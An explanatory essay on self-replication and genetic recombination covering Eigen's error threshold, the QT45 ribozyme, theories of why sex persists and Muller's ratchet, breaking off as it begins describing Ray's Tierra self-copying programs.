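# Can Self-Copying and Genetic Recombination Evolve in Artificial Agents?

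## What evolution by copying requires and how much error it can bear

Self-replication is the process by which an object brings about copies of itself. All living things come from it, and the copying is never quite exact. Bacteria, oaks and people all inherit a genome, the sequence of symbols that passes from parent to offspring, with a few new mistakes. Most species also recombine, forming a new genome from parts of two or more older ones. Animals and plants do this through sex. Copying with errors makes natural selection possible, and recombination changes the mix of genomes that selection acts on.

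Researchers have tried to create the same processes in machines since the 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann designed a self-reproducing automaton. From about 1990, biologists and programmers ran populations of short programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for computer memory. More recently, researchers have turned to AI agents, which are programs built around large neural networks. In each case, it matters which features the designers built in and which evolved. The theory for telling these apart comes mostly from biology and chemistry, but it applies to any inherited sequence, whether its symbols are nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA and RNA), machine instructions or the numerical weights of a network.

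### Heredity, variation and selection

A replicator is anything that brings about copies of itself and passes its distinctive traits on to them. *Self-Replication, Evolvability and Asynchronicity in Stochastic Worlds* (Nehaniv, 2005) gives four conditions under which a population of replicators evolves in Darwin's sense. Offspring resemble their parents because they inherit traits from them (heredity). Offspring also differ from their parents in some inherited traits (variation). Some of these differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves (selection). Finally, individuals have finite lifespans and the world has room for only a limited number of them, so one type can spread only at the expense of others.

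A small calculation shows why the first three have to occur together. Suppose a genome has ten symbols from a four-letter alphabet and only one sequence works perfectly. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, so finding the right one by random draws would take about a million tries on average. Now suppose the sequences copy themselves, each copy has one random change, and every correct symbol speeds up copying, so that improved mutants displace their parents. If all ten symbols start out wrong, the first change has a one-in-three chance of being an improvement. The last step is the hardest, because the change must hit the one wrong position out of ten and supply the right letter out of three, a chance of 1 in 30. On average, all ten steps together take about 88 mutants.

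Without variation, every copy of the first sequence would have the same ten wrong symbols. Without heredity, each new sequence would be a random draw, and the search would again take a million tries. Without selection, mutations would soon undo any progress, because a sequence with nine correct symbols would be 27 times more likely to lose one of them than to gain the tenth.

The example is an easy case for evolution because every correct symbol helps by itself. Evolution can get stuck when several changes must occur together before any of them helps. Nehaniv notes that computer scientists learned this when some of their evolving programs improved and others did not.

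The fourth condition determines how fast a type spreads. In a population of fixed size, a type that copies 10 percent faster than its rivals grows from one in a thousand to half the population in about 73 generations. In biology, a type's fitness is the rate at which it leaves surviving copies in a given environment.

Replicators can copy themselves and vary with almost no selection among them. In some chemical systems, each new molecule sticks to the one on which it formed, and neither can be copied again until they separate. The more common a type is, the larger the share of its molecules stuck in these pairs. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* (Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues, 2017) shows that such a type grows in proportion to the square root of its concentration, and that any number of types can coexist. A type that copies 10 percent faster ends up only 1.21 times as common as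 its rival and never replaces it.

### Von Neumann's description, read once and copied once

Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. The machine needs a plan to build from, but if the plan is part of the machine, a complete plan would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end.

He solved this by using one description for two purposes. The machine carries a tape that describes its body but not the tape itself. It first follows the tape as instructions to build a new body. Then it copies the tape symbol by symbol, without interpreting it, and attaches the copy to the new body. The offspring has everything its parent had, so it can reproduce in the same way.

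Von Neumann worked this out in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each take one of a fixed number of states (29 in his case) and change according to their own state and their neighbours'. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, point out that he distinguished reading from copying before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Living cells turned out to work in the same way, reading genes to make proteins and copying the same genes when they divide.

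A change to the tape affects both the offspring's body and the tape it passes on, while damage to the parent's body is not inherited. Almost any change to the tape can therefore become hereditary, provided the altered machine can still read and copy its tape.

Other things spread without doing any of this. Cotler and colleagues give the example of red dye, which spreads through water but which nobody would call an organism. Similarly, if a grid's rule turned every cell red when it had a red neighbour, red would spread because of the rule. One way to tell such cases from self-copying is to scramble the pattern. If the medium copies whatever is in it, the scrambled version spreads as well as the original did, whereas von Neumann's machine stops copying when scrambled. The difference is one of degree, since his machine also depends on the rules of its grid, and many systems described as self-copying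 fall somewhere in between.

Cotler and colleagues proved that a medium can run arbitrary computations without being able to support self-copying objects. They constructed a one-dimensional cellular automaton in which moving "heads" can carry out any computation, but each head marks the cells it has visited, and a head that meets another's mark halts permanently. Information cannot pass from one head to another, so no head can set up a working copy of itself. They compare this to a world with machinery for reading genes but none for replicating them.

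### The error threshold

Copying errors supply variation, but too many of them destroy heredity. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit for the general case in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* (1971). A simplified version divides sequences into the best type, which copies σ times as fast as the others, and a single class for all the mutants.

Let *q* be the probability that one symbol copies correctly, and *L* the number of symbols in the genome. A copy is flawless only if all *L* symbols come out right, which has probability *q*ᴸ. In the time a mutant takes to make one copy, the best type makes σ copies, and σ*q*ᴸ of these are flawless. If that number is above 1, the best type holds its place. If it is below 1, the mutants outgrow it, and it dwindles away even though it remains the fastest copier in the population. Setting σ*q*ᴸ equal to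 1 and taking logarithms gives the greatest length that selection can preserve:

*L*max = ln σ / (−ln *q*) ≈ ln σ / (1 − *q*)

The approximation is good when errors are rare. With an error rate of 0.001 per symbol and a tenfold advantage, the limit is about 2,300 symbols, since ln 10 is about 2.3. The best type's share of a settled population is (σ*q*ᴸ − 1)/(σ − 1). For the same error rate and advantage, this gives the following:

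| Genome length | Flawless copies | σ*q*ᴸ | Best type's share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 9.0 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3.7 | 30% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 1.4 | 4% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.5 | none |

Beyond the threshold, the population may survive and keep copying, but it loses the sequence that made the best type good, and selection cannot preserve that sequence if it reappears.

A bigger advantage helps little because the limit grows only with the logarithm of σ. Raising σ from 10 to 100 doubles the limit to 4,600 symbols, whereas cutting the error rate tenfold instead raises it to 23,000. The simple formula is also too pessimistic because it treats every mutation as harmful. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* extends it to cases where some mutations make no difference, which raises the limit but doesn't remove it. If half of the mutations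 in the example were harmless, the limit would again be about 4,600 symbols.

### Eigen's paradox

The threshold creates a difficulty for the origin of life. Modern cells copy DNA very accurately using large enzymes, which are encoded by long genes. Before these enzymes existed, copying must have been crude, and crude copying can't sustain genes long enough to encode them. Szilágyi and colleagues take an error rate of 1 percent as realistic for copying without efficient enzymes. With an advantage of about 2.7, the longest sustainable sequence is then 100 symbols. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* points out that a gene of that length could specify a protein of only 33 amino acids, and it is hard to see how so short a protein could work as an enzyme.

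Eigen and his colleague Peter Schuster proposed splitting the information among several short sequences, each below the threshold. Because these would otherwise compete until only one remained, each sequence in their scheme, the hypercycle, helps the next one to copy, and the last helps the first. But a mutant that accepts help and gives none, called a parasite, can spread until the whole cycle collapses. Another kind of mutant helps the wrong member and so creates a shorter cycle, which displaces the longer one and loses information. Szilágyi and colleagues write that "the hypercycle does not work", and their case is strong because the scheme fails under the mutations it was supposed to withstand.

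Keeping the molecules from mixing freely looks more promising. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* (Higgs, 2026) describes a model in which copying molecules sit on a square grid and copy only their neighbours. Each copying event has a probability *M* of producing a useless parasite. When the molecules mix freely, the copiers die out at any value of *M* above zero, because parasites are as likely to be copied as copiers are. When the molecules stay put, copiers are surrounded mostly by other copiers and survive until *M* reaches about 0.14, a threshold that depends on the model's birth and death rates. Enclosing the molecules in small membrane sacs works better still, because sacs full of parasites grow slowly and other sacs outcompete them.

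Higgs mentions a chemical effect that also helps. A growing strand tends to stall after a wrong letter, so the strands that reach full length contain fewer errors than expected from the raw error rate. But stalling also leaves many strands unfinished, and Higgs doesn't regard the problem as solved.

### RNA that copies itself

The other way to weaken the paradox is to find a copier short enough that crude copying suffices. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, is the obvious candidate. Quanta Magazine's *Did Life Begin in an RNA World?* (2026) explains that in modern cells DNA encodes the proteins and proteins copy the DNA, but some RNA molecules, called ribozymes, speed up chemical reactions as proteins do, so RNA can be both the gene and the catalyst.

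Until recently, the ribozymes that copy RNA were 150 to 300 nucleotides long and could not copy themselves. In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) searched a pool of about 12 trillion random sequences for smaller ones. They found three unrelated molecules with some copying ability, and 18 rounds of laboratory selection followed by trimming produced QT45, a ribozyme of 45 nucleotides. It works in slightly alkaline ice and joins ready-made blocks of three nucleotides.

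Copying RNA takes two steps, first making a complement, in which each letter is replaced by its pairing partner, and then making the original sequence from that complement. The ribozyme QT45 has done both, in separate reactions. Given all 64 possible three-letter blocks, it made its complement with a yield of about 0.2 percent in 72 days, and 94.1 percent of the letters were correct. Making QT45 from the complement also took 72 days, with a similar yield. For that step the researchers had to supply chosen blocks, including one of six letters, because the ribozyme otherwise sticks to its complement and the reaction stops.

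At 94.1 percent accuracy per letter, about 6 percent of 45-letter copies would be flawless if errors fell evenly, and by the simple formula the intact sequence would need to copy more than 15 times as fast as its mutants. Gianni and colleagues calculated more carefully, using the measured activities of thousands of mutants, and found that working versions would make up less than 0.5 percent of the population at the accuracy they observed. At 97.4 percent, which a larger ribozyme has reached, the share would be around 12 percent. On Higgs's grid, a 45-letter copier would need much higher accuracy, about 99.7 percent per letter, to stay under a threshold of 0.14 if every mutation were harmful.

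Higgs says QT45 demonstrates that ribozymes can self-replicate, and he rates this part of the case for an RNA-based origin of life as very strong. The review *Brave new RNA world(s)* calls the result partial self-copying, still far from open-ended evolution. The review's description fits the experiment better, since nobody has yet run the two steps as a repeating cycle in which QT45 does all the copying. Szokoli, Hingey and colleagues (2026), in *Cryo-EM of a nucleotide-polymerizing ribozyme enables its predictive improvement*, add that no ribozyme can yet copy itself from single nucleotides. Still, the gap in Eigen's paradox is far narrower for a copier of 45 letters than for one of 200. Gianni and colleagues also saw unfinished copies join with pieces of the ribozyme without any catalyst, a crude form of recombination that spoiled some measurements.

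### What selection for copying alone leaves behind

The threshold limits how much information selection can preserve but doesn't determine which information is preserved. The best-known evidence on the latter comes from the biologist Sol Spiegelman's laboratory in the 1960s. His group worked with Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria and has an RNA genome. They put the RNA in a test tube with raw materials and purified Qβ replicase, the enzyme that copies it. After a while they moved a little of the product to a fresh tube with the same ingredients, and they repeated this transfer many times.

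Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) reported that by the 74th transfer the RNA had lost 83 percent of its original genome and multiplied much faster. The group later measured its rate at about 15 times that of the viral RNA. Short molecules take less time to copy, so any deletion that did not interfere with copying gave its carrier an advantage. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that the final molecule had lost all three of its original genes but kept the stretch that the replicase recognises.

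The experimenters chose the ingredients and the moment of transfer, but they didn't pick out the short molecules, which took over because they were copied faster. The experimenters also supplied the enzyme, which made the virus's genes useless. In a bacterium, a Qβ genome without a replicase gene would have to rely on enzyme from other viruses. Because the RNA depended on supplied enzyme, it was not copying itself in von Neumann's sense, and the experiment is evidence about what happens to functions that the surroundings make unnecessary.

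In a variation on the experiment, the group added a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that hinders RNA copying. Over 25 transfers, the RNA picked up three single-letter changes and became more resistant to the chemical. Selection for copying, which tends to remove whatever copying does not require, can also produce something new when copying requires it.

### Why mutation rates fall but do not reach zero

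A genome usually encodes the machinery that copies it, so the error rate itself can evolve. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a lineage that copies more accurately leaves more intact descendants, and the genes responsible for the accuracy spread with them.

The gains shrink quickly, though. In a genome of 1,000 symbols, cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand raises the proportion of flawless copies from 37 to 90 percent. The next tenfold cut raises it to 99 percent, and the one after that to 99.9 percent. Another would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. In a population of 1,000, chance differences in who leaves offspring outweigh an advantage that small, so selection has almost no effect on it. The geneticist Michael Lynch proposed in 2010 that this limit on selection explains why mutation rates stop falling where they do. Greater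 accuracy also takes more time and energy, because each symbol has to be checked.

In a population with perfect copying, selection could act only on the types already present. Eigen argued that the best accuracy for further evolution is therefore just high enough to preserve the information gained so far, since lower accuracy produces more mutants. A population would adapt fastest at that accuracy, but selection within the population does not generally lead there, because errors harm the next generation, while a useful mutation is rare and may come much later. Programs, by contrast, start with almost perfect copying because computers rarely make errors when they copy files, so experimenters usually have to add the errors.

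One way sloppy copying can spread is by producing a very useful mutation, because the high mutation rate is then inherited along with that mutation in the same genome. Recombination can separate the two. It also affects a slower kind of decay that occurs even below the error threshold. In a finite population without recombination, the least-mutated genomes can be lost by chance and not come back, a process geneticists call Muller's ratchet.

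## Why living organisms recombine their genes

An organism that survives to reproduce has a set of genes that works. Recombination breaks up that set and gives the offspring an untested mixture. In many species it also requires a mate, and about half the offspring are males, which bear no young. Lineages that simply copied themselves would avoid these disadvantages, yet they are rare. Otto (2009), in *The Evolutionary Enigma of Sex*, estimates that only about 0.1 percent of named animal species are exclusively asexual, and fewer than 1 percent of flowering plant species are largely asexual. Nearly all of these asexual species have close sexual relatives, which suggests that asexual lineages arise often but seldom last.

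### What recombination costs

Otto compares parents to poker players who have just won a round. They would refuse to shuffle their cards with another winner's, because a straight and three queens are both strong hands but a mixture of the two is probably weak.

For example, suppose one gene has versions A and a, another has B and b, and the combinations AB and ab leave twice as many offspring as Ab and aB. After selection, the population is half AB and half ab. Asexual reproduction keeps it that way. If the organisms instead mate at random and the genes recombine freely, half of the matings join AB with ab, and half of the offspring from those matings are Ab or aB. A quarter of all offspring then have an inferior combination, and average fitness falls by 12.5 percent, a loss biologists call the recombination load.

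Sexual reproduction can have a larger disadvantage in species with separate sexes, which the biologist John Maynard Smith described in the 1970s. Suppose every female raises two surviving offspring. A sexual female has one son and one daughter on average, while an asexual female has two daughters. If asexual females make up a fraction *q* of the population, their share in the next generation is 2*q*/(1 + *q*). Starting from one individual in 1,000, they would make up half the population after 10 generations and 99.9 percent after 20.

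Gibson, Delph and Lively (2017), in *The two‐fold cost of sex*, measured this cost in a New Zealand freshwater snail that has both sexual and asexual females. In each of four years, they put 800 young snails from a lake into each of six outdoor tanks and left them for about a year, long enough for one new generation. Asexual snails have at least three sets of chromosomes instead of two, so the researchers could identify them by the amount of DNA in their cells. The asexual share started at 29 percent and rose 1.60-fold, close to the 1.55-fold rise that the formula predicts. The best estimate of the cost was 2.14-fold (95 percent confidence interval 1.81 to 2.55).

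The factor of two assumes that sexual females put half their resources into sons and that both kinds of female raise equally many offspring. *A female-biased sex ratio reduces the twofold cost of sex* (Kobayashi and Hasegawa, 2016) found a factor below two in thrips, tiny insects whose sexual strain produced more daughters than sons. If three-quarters of the offspring were daughters, the factor would be 1.33. Asexual females can also be less fertile or have young that are less likely to survive, as in five of ten cases that Gibson and colleagues cite.

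*Is facultative sex the best of both worlds* explains that the twofold cost of sex usually comes from producing males. Biologists once attributed this cost to the mixing of genes, because a sexual mother passes on only half of hers. Baker's yeast has two mating types but no males, so it can recombine its genes without this cost.

### When more variation helps selection

The oldest explanation for sex, which the biologist August Weismann gave in 1889, is that it produces the variation selection needs. But Otto points out that recombination sometimes reduces variation, and that the variation it does produce is often harmful, as with the mismatched combinations above.

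Recombination can reduce or increase variation, depending on which versions of genes already occur together. Suppose each of two genes has a good and a bad version, and each genome scores one point per good version. If half the population has both good versions and the other half has neither, every score is 2 or 0. Recombination turns some of these into 1s, so selection has smaller differences to act on. If instead half the genomes have only the good version of the first gene and the other half have only the good version of the second, every score is 1. Recombination then produces some 2s and 0s, and selection can favour the 2s.

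Recombination helps selection when good versions of different genes occur in separate genomes more often than expected by chance. *Predicting the Evolution of Sex on Complex Fitness Landscapes* notes that the leading theories all rely on harmful associations between genes but differ over their cause. In some theories, these associations come from chance acting together with selection, and in others they come from the way genes affect one another.

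Without such a cause, recombination tends to disappear. From the 1950s on, theorists modelled genes that raise or lower the recombination rate in their carriers. In populations where selection had already made the best gene combinations common, the only genes that spread were those that lowered the rate, even though the models left out the disadvantage of producing males.

### Good mutations in competing genomes

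Ronald Fisher and Hermann Muller, two founders of evolutionary genetics, described one reason for recombination in the early 1930s. In an asexual population, two useful mutations that arise in different individuals cannot come together in one genome. Their carriers compete, and the losing mutation disappears unless it arises again in the winner's descendants. Biologists call this competition clonal interference. With recombination, some offspring can inherit both mutations.

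The benefit of combining useful mutations through recombination depends on how often they spread at the same time. In a population of a million, a mutation with a 5 percent advantage takes about 280 generations to grow from one copy to half the population. If a useful mutation arises somewhere in the population every ten generations, another 28 appear in the meantime. On average, only one or two of them arise in a genome that already has the first. In a population of 1,000 with the same mutation rate per genome, useful mutations would be 10,000 generations apart. Each would spread or vanish long before the next one arose, so recombination would have no useful mutations to bring together.

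Recombination can bring together useful mutations that arose in different genomes, but it can also separate two that sometimes arise in the same genome. William Hill and Alan Robertson's 1966 work explains why these effects do not cancel out. Genomes with two good mutations spread quickly and those with none die out, so this variation soon disappears. Two genomes with one good mutation each are about equally fit, so neither quickly displaces the other. Most of the remaining good mutations therefore end up in genomes that also have bad versions of other genes. A gene that increases recombination brings some of the good mutations together, and it then spreads along with the combinations it helped to create.

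Otto considers this the most promising explanation. It works whether or not genes affect one another, and it works in very large populations if selection acts on many genes at once. But it explains infrequent sex more easily than frequent sex. As individuals mate more often, the disadvantage of sex rises in proportion, while the benefit shrinks because earlier mating has already brought many of the good mutations together. In Otto's simulations of two genes, when sex carried a disadvantage, low levels of it evolved more readily than high ones.

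### A thousand generations of yeast

Biologists have tested the theory in microbes and, more recently, in self-copying programs. The most detailed evidence comes from McDonald, Rice and Desai (2016), who grew six sexual and twelve asexual populations of baker's yeast for about 1,000 generations, each with an effective size of around 100,000 cells. Each population started from a single clone, so almost all the variation came from new mutations.

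The sexual populations also reproduced asexually most of the time, but every 90 generations the researchers made them mate. The cells had genes for drug resistance and for making certain nutrients, which let the researchers kill more than 99.9 percent of those that had not mated. As a control, the researchers mixed pairs of asexual populations every 90 generations. Mixing cells without recombining their genes did not speed up adaptation.

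The sexual populations adapted significantly faster. The researchers then sequenced four populations of each kind every 90 generations and followed the mutations that became common enough to detect. In the asexual populations, 143 of 183 mutations had spread to more than 80 percent of the population by the end, and mutations that changed a protein were about as likely to spread this far as those that did not. In the sexual populations, only 27 of 167 mutations spread this far, and 22 of these changed a protein. Selection separated useful mutations from useless ones much more effectively in the sexual populations.

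The mutations' frequencies over time explain the difference. In the asexual populations, groups of unrelated mutations in the same genome rose and fell together, and some groups that had been spreading died out because a fitter group overtook them. In the sexual populations, most mutations rose or fell independently.

To find out which mutations were beneficial, the researchers crossed evolved cells with their ancestor, which placed each mutation in many different genomes, and tracked for 70 generations whether it became more or less common. Every group of mutations that had taken over an asexual population contained at least one beneficial mutation, but some also contained harmful ones, which had spread only because they were in the same genome as beneficial ones. The researchers found no clearly harmful mutation that had taken over a sexual population. One mutation that took over a sexual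 population reduced fitness in the ancestor but was beneficial in the evolved cells.

This is strong evidence that recombination relieves competition between good mutations and separates them from bad ones. Because the researchers made the yeast mate every 90 generations, the experiment doesn't show that yeast would evolve to mate that often.

### Some sex or a lot of it

In *Experimental tests on the evolution of sex and recombination*, Parée and Teotónio review many other experiments comparing sexual and asexual populations and conclude that sex generally speeds up adaptation to harsh new environments. In mild conditions, one experiment found an advantage for sex, another found no difference, and a third found that sex reduced fitness. The experiment that found no difference in mild conditions was *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations* (Gray and Goddard,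 2012), in which yeast benefited from sex at 37°C but not at a comfortable 30°C. At 37°C, raising the mutation rate slowed adaptation in asexual populations but not in sexual ones, as expected if useful mutations were stuck in genomes with harmful ones.

There is much less evidence that frequent sex is better than occasional sex. In a yeast experiment that Parée and Teotónio describe, populations that mated every 40 generations adapted no better than those that mated every 120. In a green alga, two rounds of mating over about 150 generations worked better than one, but a third added nothing. Parée and Teotónio suggest that frequent mating may improve selection but also break up good combinations of genes, so that the two effects partly cancel out. A shortage of genetic variation is not an obvious explanation, because these populations began with plenty of it.

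A gene for more recombination can also spread without helping the population. One mutation in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* leaves the number of exchanges between chromosomes unchanged but moves them towards the middle, where there is less useful variation to recombine. Populations with the mutation adapted less well, but selection still favoured it because it increased recombination near itself on the chromosome and so spread with the good combinations that formed there.

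*The Origin and the Adaptive Function of Genetic Recombination in Sexual Reproduction* (2026) describes the advantage of the variation that recombination produces as "small but clear". The experiments support that description for occasional sex, but they do not explain why most animals have to mate every time they reproduce.

### Muller's ratchet

Recombination may also matter when no useful mutations are arising, because it can stop the ratchet that Muller described in 1964. Mutations that reverse harmful ones are so rare in a long genome that an asexual population can almost never regain its least-mutated genomes once it loses them by chance. The next-best genomes are then the best available until the population loses those too, and each loss is called a "click" of the ratchet.

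The standard model, which John Haigh analysed in 1978, has three quantities. The population has *N* members, each new genome receives *U* new harmful mutations on average, and each mutation reduces fitness by a fraction *s*. Mutation adds to the load while selection removes the most heavily loaded genomes. In a very large population the two balance when the average genome has *U*/*s* harmful mutations. The numbers then follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare independent events, and the number of genomes with no harmful mutations is

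*n*₀ = *N* · exp(−*U*/*s*)

For *N* = 1,000, *U* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.02, the average genome has five harmful mutations. Since exp(−5) is about 0.0067, only about seven individuals have none. Changing one quantity at a time shows what protects them:

| Population (*N*) | New mutations per genome (*U*) | Harm per mutation (*s*) | Mutation-free individuals (*n*₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 7 |
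| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | fewer than 1 |

Halving the mutation rate helps more than making the population ten times larger. Mild mutations are more dangerous here than severe ones because selection removes them more slowly, so they accumulate.

In the first case, each of the seven leaves one mutation-free offspring on average, but the actual number varies. The chance that all seven leave none in the same generation is only about 1 in 1,100. More often, their number drifts down to zero over several generations. The roughly 34 individuals with a single harmful mutation are then the fittest. Their number shrinks towards seven, and the process repeats.

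The ratchet's pace is hard to predict. Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2007), in *How often does the ratchet click?*, report that Haigh found the time between clicks to be roughly proportional to *n*₀ when *n*₀ was between 1 and about 25. According to Metzger and Eule (2013), in *Muller's ratchet with overlapping generations*, later work showed that the product *n*₀*s* matters more. Clicks are frequent when this product is small and become exponentially rare when it is far above 1. The product is 0.13 in the example, and raising it to 10 would take a population of about 74,000.

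Recombination can restore mutation-free genomes to a population that has lost them. If two parents each have one harmful mutation, in different genes that recombine freely, a quarter of their offspring inherit neither mutation and another quarter inherit both. Selection then removes many of the genomes with both mutations.

A little recombination is enough to do this. *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation* modelled plants that produce most of their seeds asexually. In a population of 1,000, a recombination rate of 6 percent restored the least-mutated class within a single generation cycle. Without recombination, the estimated time between clicks of the ratchet ranged from 32 to 3,570 generations, depending on the formula and the harm per mutation. The ratchet is a good explanation for why asexual species seldom last, but a clone that can replace its sexual rivals in 20 generations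 may do so before it declines much.

### Harmful mutations that compound one another

In the 1980s the biologist Alexey Kondrashov proposed a benefit of recombination that does not depend on chance and so applies in populations of any size. It arises if harmful mutations do more damage together than expected from their separate effects.

Suppose genomes with zero, one and two harmful mutations have fitnesses of 1, 0.95 and 0.60. If two parents with one mutation each reproduce asexually, their offspring also have one each. If the parents recombine freely instead, a quarter of the offspring have none, half have one and a quarter have two. Average fitness drops from 0.95 to 0.875, but selection removes many mutations two at a time. Among the survivors, the average number of mutations falls from 1 to 0.89. If the second mutation did no more damage than the first, the average would fall only to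 0.97.

The short-term loss of fitness from recombination limits the theory. Otto gives an example in which each of two mutations alone reduces fitness by 10 percent, so both together would leave 81 percent of the original fitness if their effects were independent. Selection maintains frequent recombination only if the actual fitness with both mutations is between about 78 and 81 percent. Above that range the mutations do not compound each other's harm, and below it recombination produces too many very unfit offspring.

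Most pairs of genes would have to fall within this narrow range, and laboratory studies have not found that they do. Some pairs compound, others partly cancel out, and the effects vary widely in size. Peck, Waxman and Welch (2012) argue in *Hidden Epistastic Interactions Can Favour the Evolution of Sex and Recombination* that compounding could favour sex while being almost impossible to detect with current methods. Evidence from fruit flies in *Accelerated inbreeding depression suggests synergistic epistasis for deleterious mutations in Drosophila melanogaster* supports compounding in at least one species, but researchers have not yet shown that the pattern the theory depends on is common.

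### Changing environments and parasites

Sex needs a large advantage that acts within a few generations to offset the disadvantage of producing males. One proposal is that sex protects parents against an unpredictable environment. In 1975 the biologist George Williams compared asexual reproduction to buying many copies of one lottery ticket, and sexual reproduction to buying different tickets.

*The Ecological Hypotheses* (Lively, 2024) illustrates the idea with crops. Over five years, a uniform crop yields 350, 400, 300, 100 and 50 units, and a mixed crop yields 250, 250, 200, 200 and 200. The uniform crop has the higher average, 240 against 220. But populations grow by multiplication, so the geometric mean is a better measure of long-term success, and it is higher for the mixed crop, 219 against 184. For this advantage to preserve sex, however, the environment would have to change drastically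 within tens of generations, before a clone replaced the sexual population, and changes such as ice ages are much too slow.

Variation in space might also help sexual reproduction persist. If a clone can use only one of several kinds of food or habitat, it cannot displace a varied sexual population from all of them. But new clones keep arising from sexual ancestors, and over time they could fill every niche.

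Parasites can change fast enough to favor recombination. As a clone spreads, its genotype (its particular set of gene versions) becomes the most common in the population. Parasites that can infect it find more hosts than their rivals do, so they multiply. Infection reduces the clone's reproduction, and its numbers fall. Sexual parents have varied offspring, many with rare genotypes that the current parasites infect less easily. Biologists call this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

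The New Zealand snails fit this account. In the tanks, where the parasitic worms that sterilise the snails could not spread, asexual snails gained at about the full twofold rate. Gibson and colleagues left infected snails out of that count. In the lake, where the worms do spread, sexual snails made up about 71 percent of the young the researchers collected. Earlier field and laboratory studies of the species found that common clones became unusually heavily infected and then declined.

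The hypothesis is less secure as a general explanation. Parasites select against common genotypes, whether sexual or asexual, so a sufficiently varied set of clones could escape them too. Otto reports that in some models, high rates of recombination evolve only if the favored gene combinations change every two to five generations, which usually requires very strong selection. Agrawal (2006), in *Similarity Selection and the Evolution of Sex*, notes that when hosts meet parasites at random, parasites often select against sex. Sex evolves more easily if offspring are likely to meet their mother's parasites, because being different from her then helps them.

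### How recombination may have begun

Recombination may have started for reasons largely unrelated to why it persists. Cells use much of the same machinery to repair DNA. When a chromosome breaks, proteins can find a matching sequence and use it as a template for the damaged part. *The biological and evolutionary consequences of competition between DNA sequences* notes that the first recombination gene found in the bacterium *E. coli*, *recA*, seemed to be a repair gene. Repair is still the main job of *RAD51*, its counterpart in animals, plants and fungi. This would explain where the machinery came from but not why organisms mate, since a cell that has just copied its chromosomes already has a matching sequence of its own.

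The same paper suggests that the first beneficiaries of sex may have been mobile genetic elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome. In an asexual lineage, an element that harms its carriers declines along with them. With sex, it can copy itself into chromosomes from the other parent and reach all the offspring instead of half. A rare element that always did this would double its share every generation, so it could spread even while reducing its carriers' fitness by almost half. An element that caused cells to fuse and mix their DNA could therefore have spread without benefiting the cells. This could explain how sex began, but not why lineages that give it up seldom last.

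### Recombination without reproduction in bacteria

Bacteria reproduce by dividing in two, but they can acquire DNA at any time from cells that are not their parents, a process called horizontal transfer. Some bacteria take up loose DNA that dead cells have released. Others receive it through direct contact with a living cell, or from a virus that has picked up DNA from a previous host. The new piece may replace a matching part of the genome or add a gene that the cell lacked, such as one for antibiotic resistance. The transfer produces no new cell, usually goes in one direction, and involves only a small part of the genome. Bacteria can therefore recombine their genes without using resources to produce males, and while keeping most of a successful genome intact.

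Horizontal transfer can still bring the main benefit of sex. Parée and Teotónio describe an experiment in which *E. coli* cells in some populations could pass DNA to one another through direct contact. A beneficial mutation spread significantly faster in these populations than in populations without this ability, and the ability helped more when the mutation rate was higher.

DNA from dead cells seems a less promising source, because cells with many harmful mutations are more likely to die. In the model in *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet*, DNA from dead cells in a very large population contains about *U*/*s* + 1 harmful mutations per genome, one more than the living cells have. With the numbers used above for the ratchet, that would be six instead of five. Taking up this DNA therefore adds more harmful mutations than it removes, on average.

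The ratchet nevertheless stopped in the model when cells took up genes often enough. A cell sometimes replaces a damaged gene with an intact one, which can restore a genome the population had lost. Selection then favours the restored genome and removes many of the cells that picked up damaged genes. Larger populations needed less uptake to stop the ratchet.

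## Evolution from a hand-written self-copying program in Tierra

Tierra is the best-known early experiment with self-copying programs. Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, designed it in 1989 and described it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Its programs exchanged code as haphazardly as bacteria exchange DNA. In most earlier simulations of evolution, Ray argued, the organisms were only lists of data, and rules written by the simulator's author determined which lists were copied. He wanted programs that copied themselves, so that competition among them would determine which ones spread. He did not try to reproduce the origin of life. Tierra is a seeded experiment, meaning that it starts from a hand-written self-copying program, called the ancestor.

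### A machine language that tolerates mutation

Almost any random change to ordinary machine code stops the program from working. Ray (1993), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology*, suspected that this was partly because there are so many possible instructions. Machine instructions often contain numbers, such as the address of the next piece of code to run, so there can be billions of different instructions. The genetic code has only 64 three-letter words. Tierra's language has 32 instructions, none of which contains a number. Every pattern of five bits is a valid instruction, and if a program reaches one it cannot carry out, it registers an error and moves on.

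Without numbers, programs need another way to refer to places in memory. Ray borrowed an idea from molecules, which recognise one another by shape. Two of the instructions, 0 and 1, do nothing when run, but strings of them serve as labels, called templates. If 0001 follows a jump instruction, the system searches in both directions for the nearest 1110, the complementary pattern, and the program continues from there. The search can continue past the program's own boundary, and much of what later evolved depended on this.

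Tierra's virtual computer exists only as software on an ordinary machine. Ray chose this design partly for safety, because programs in Tierra's language are just data to any other computer.

### How the ancestor copies itself

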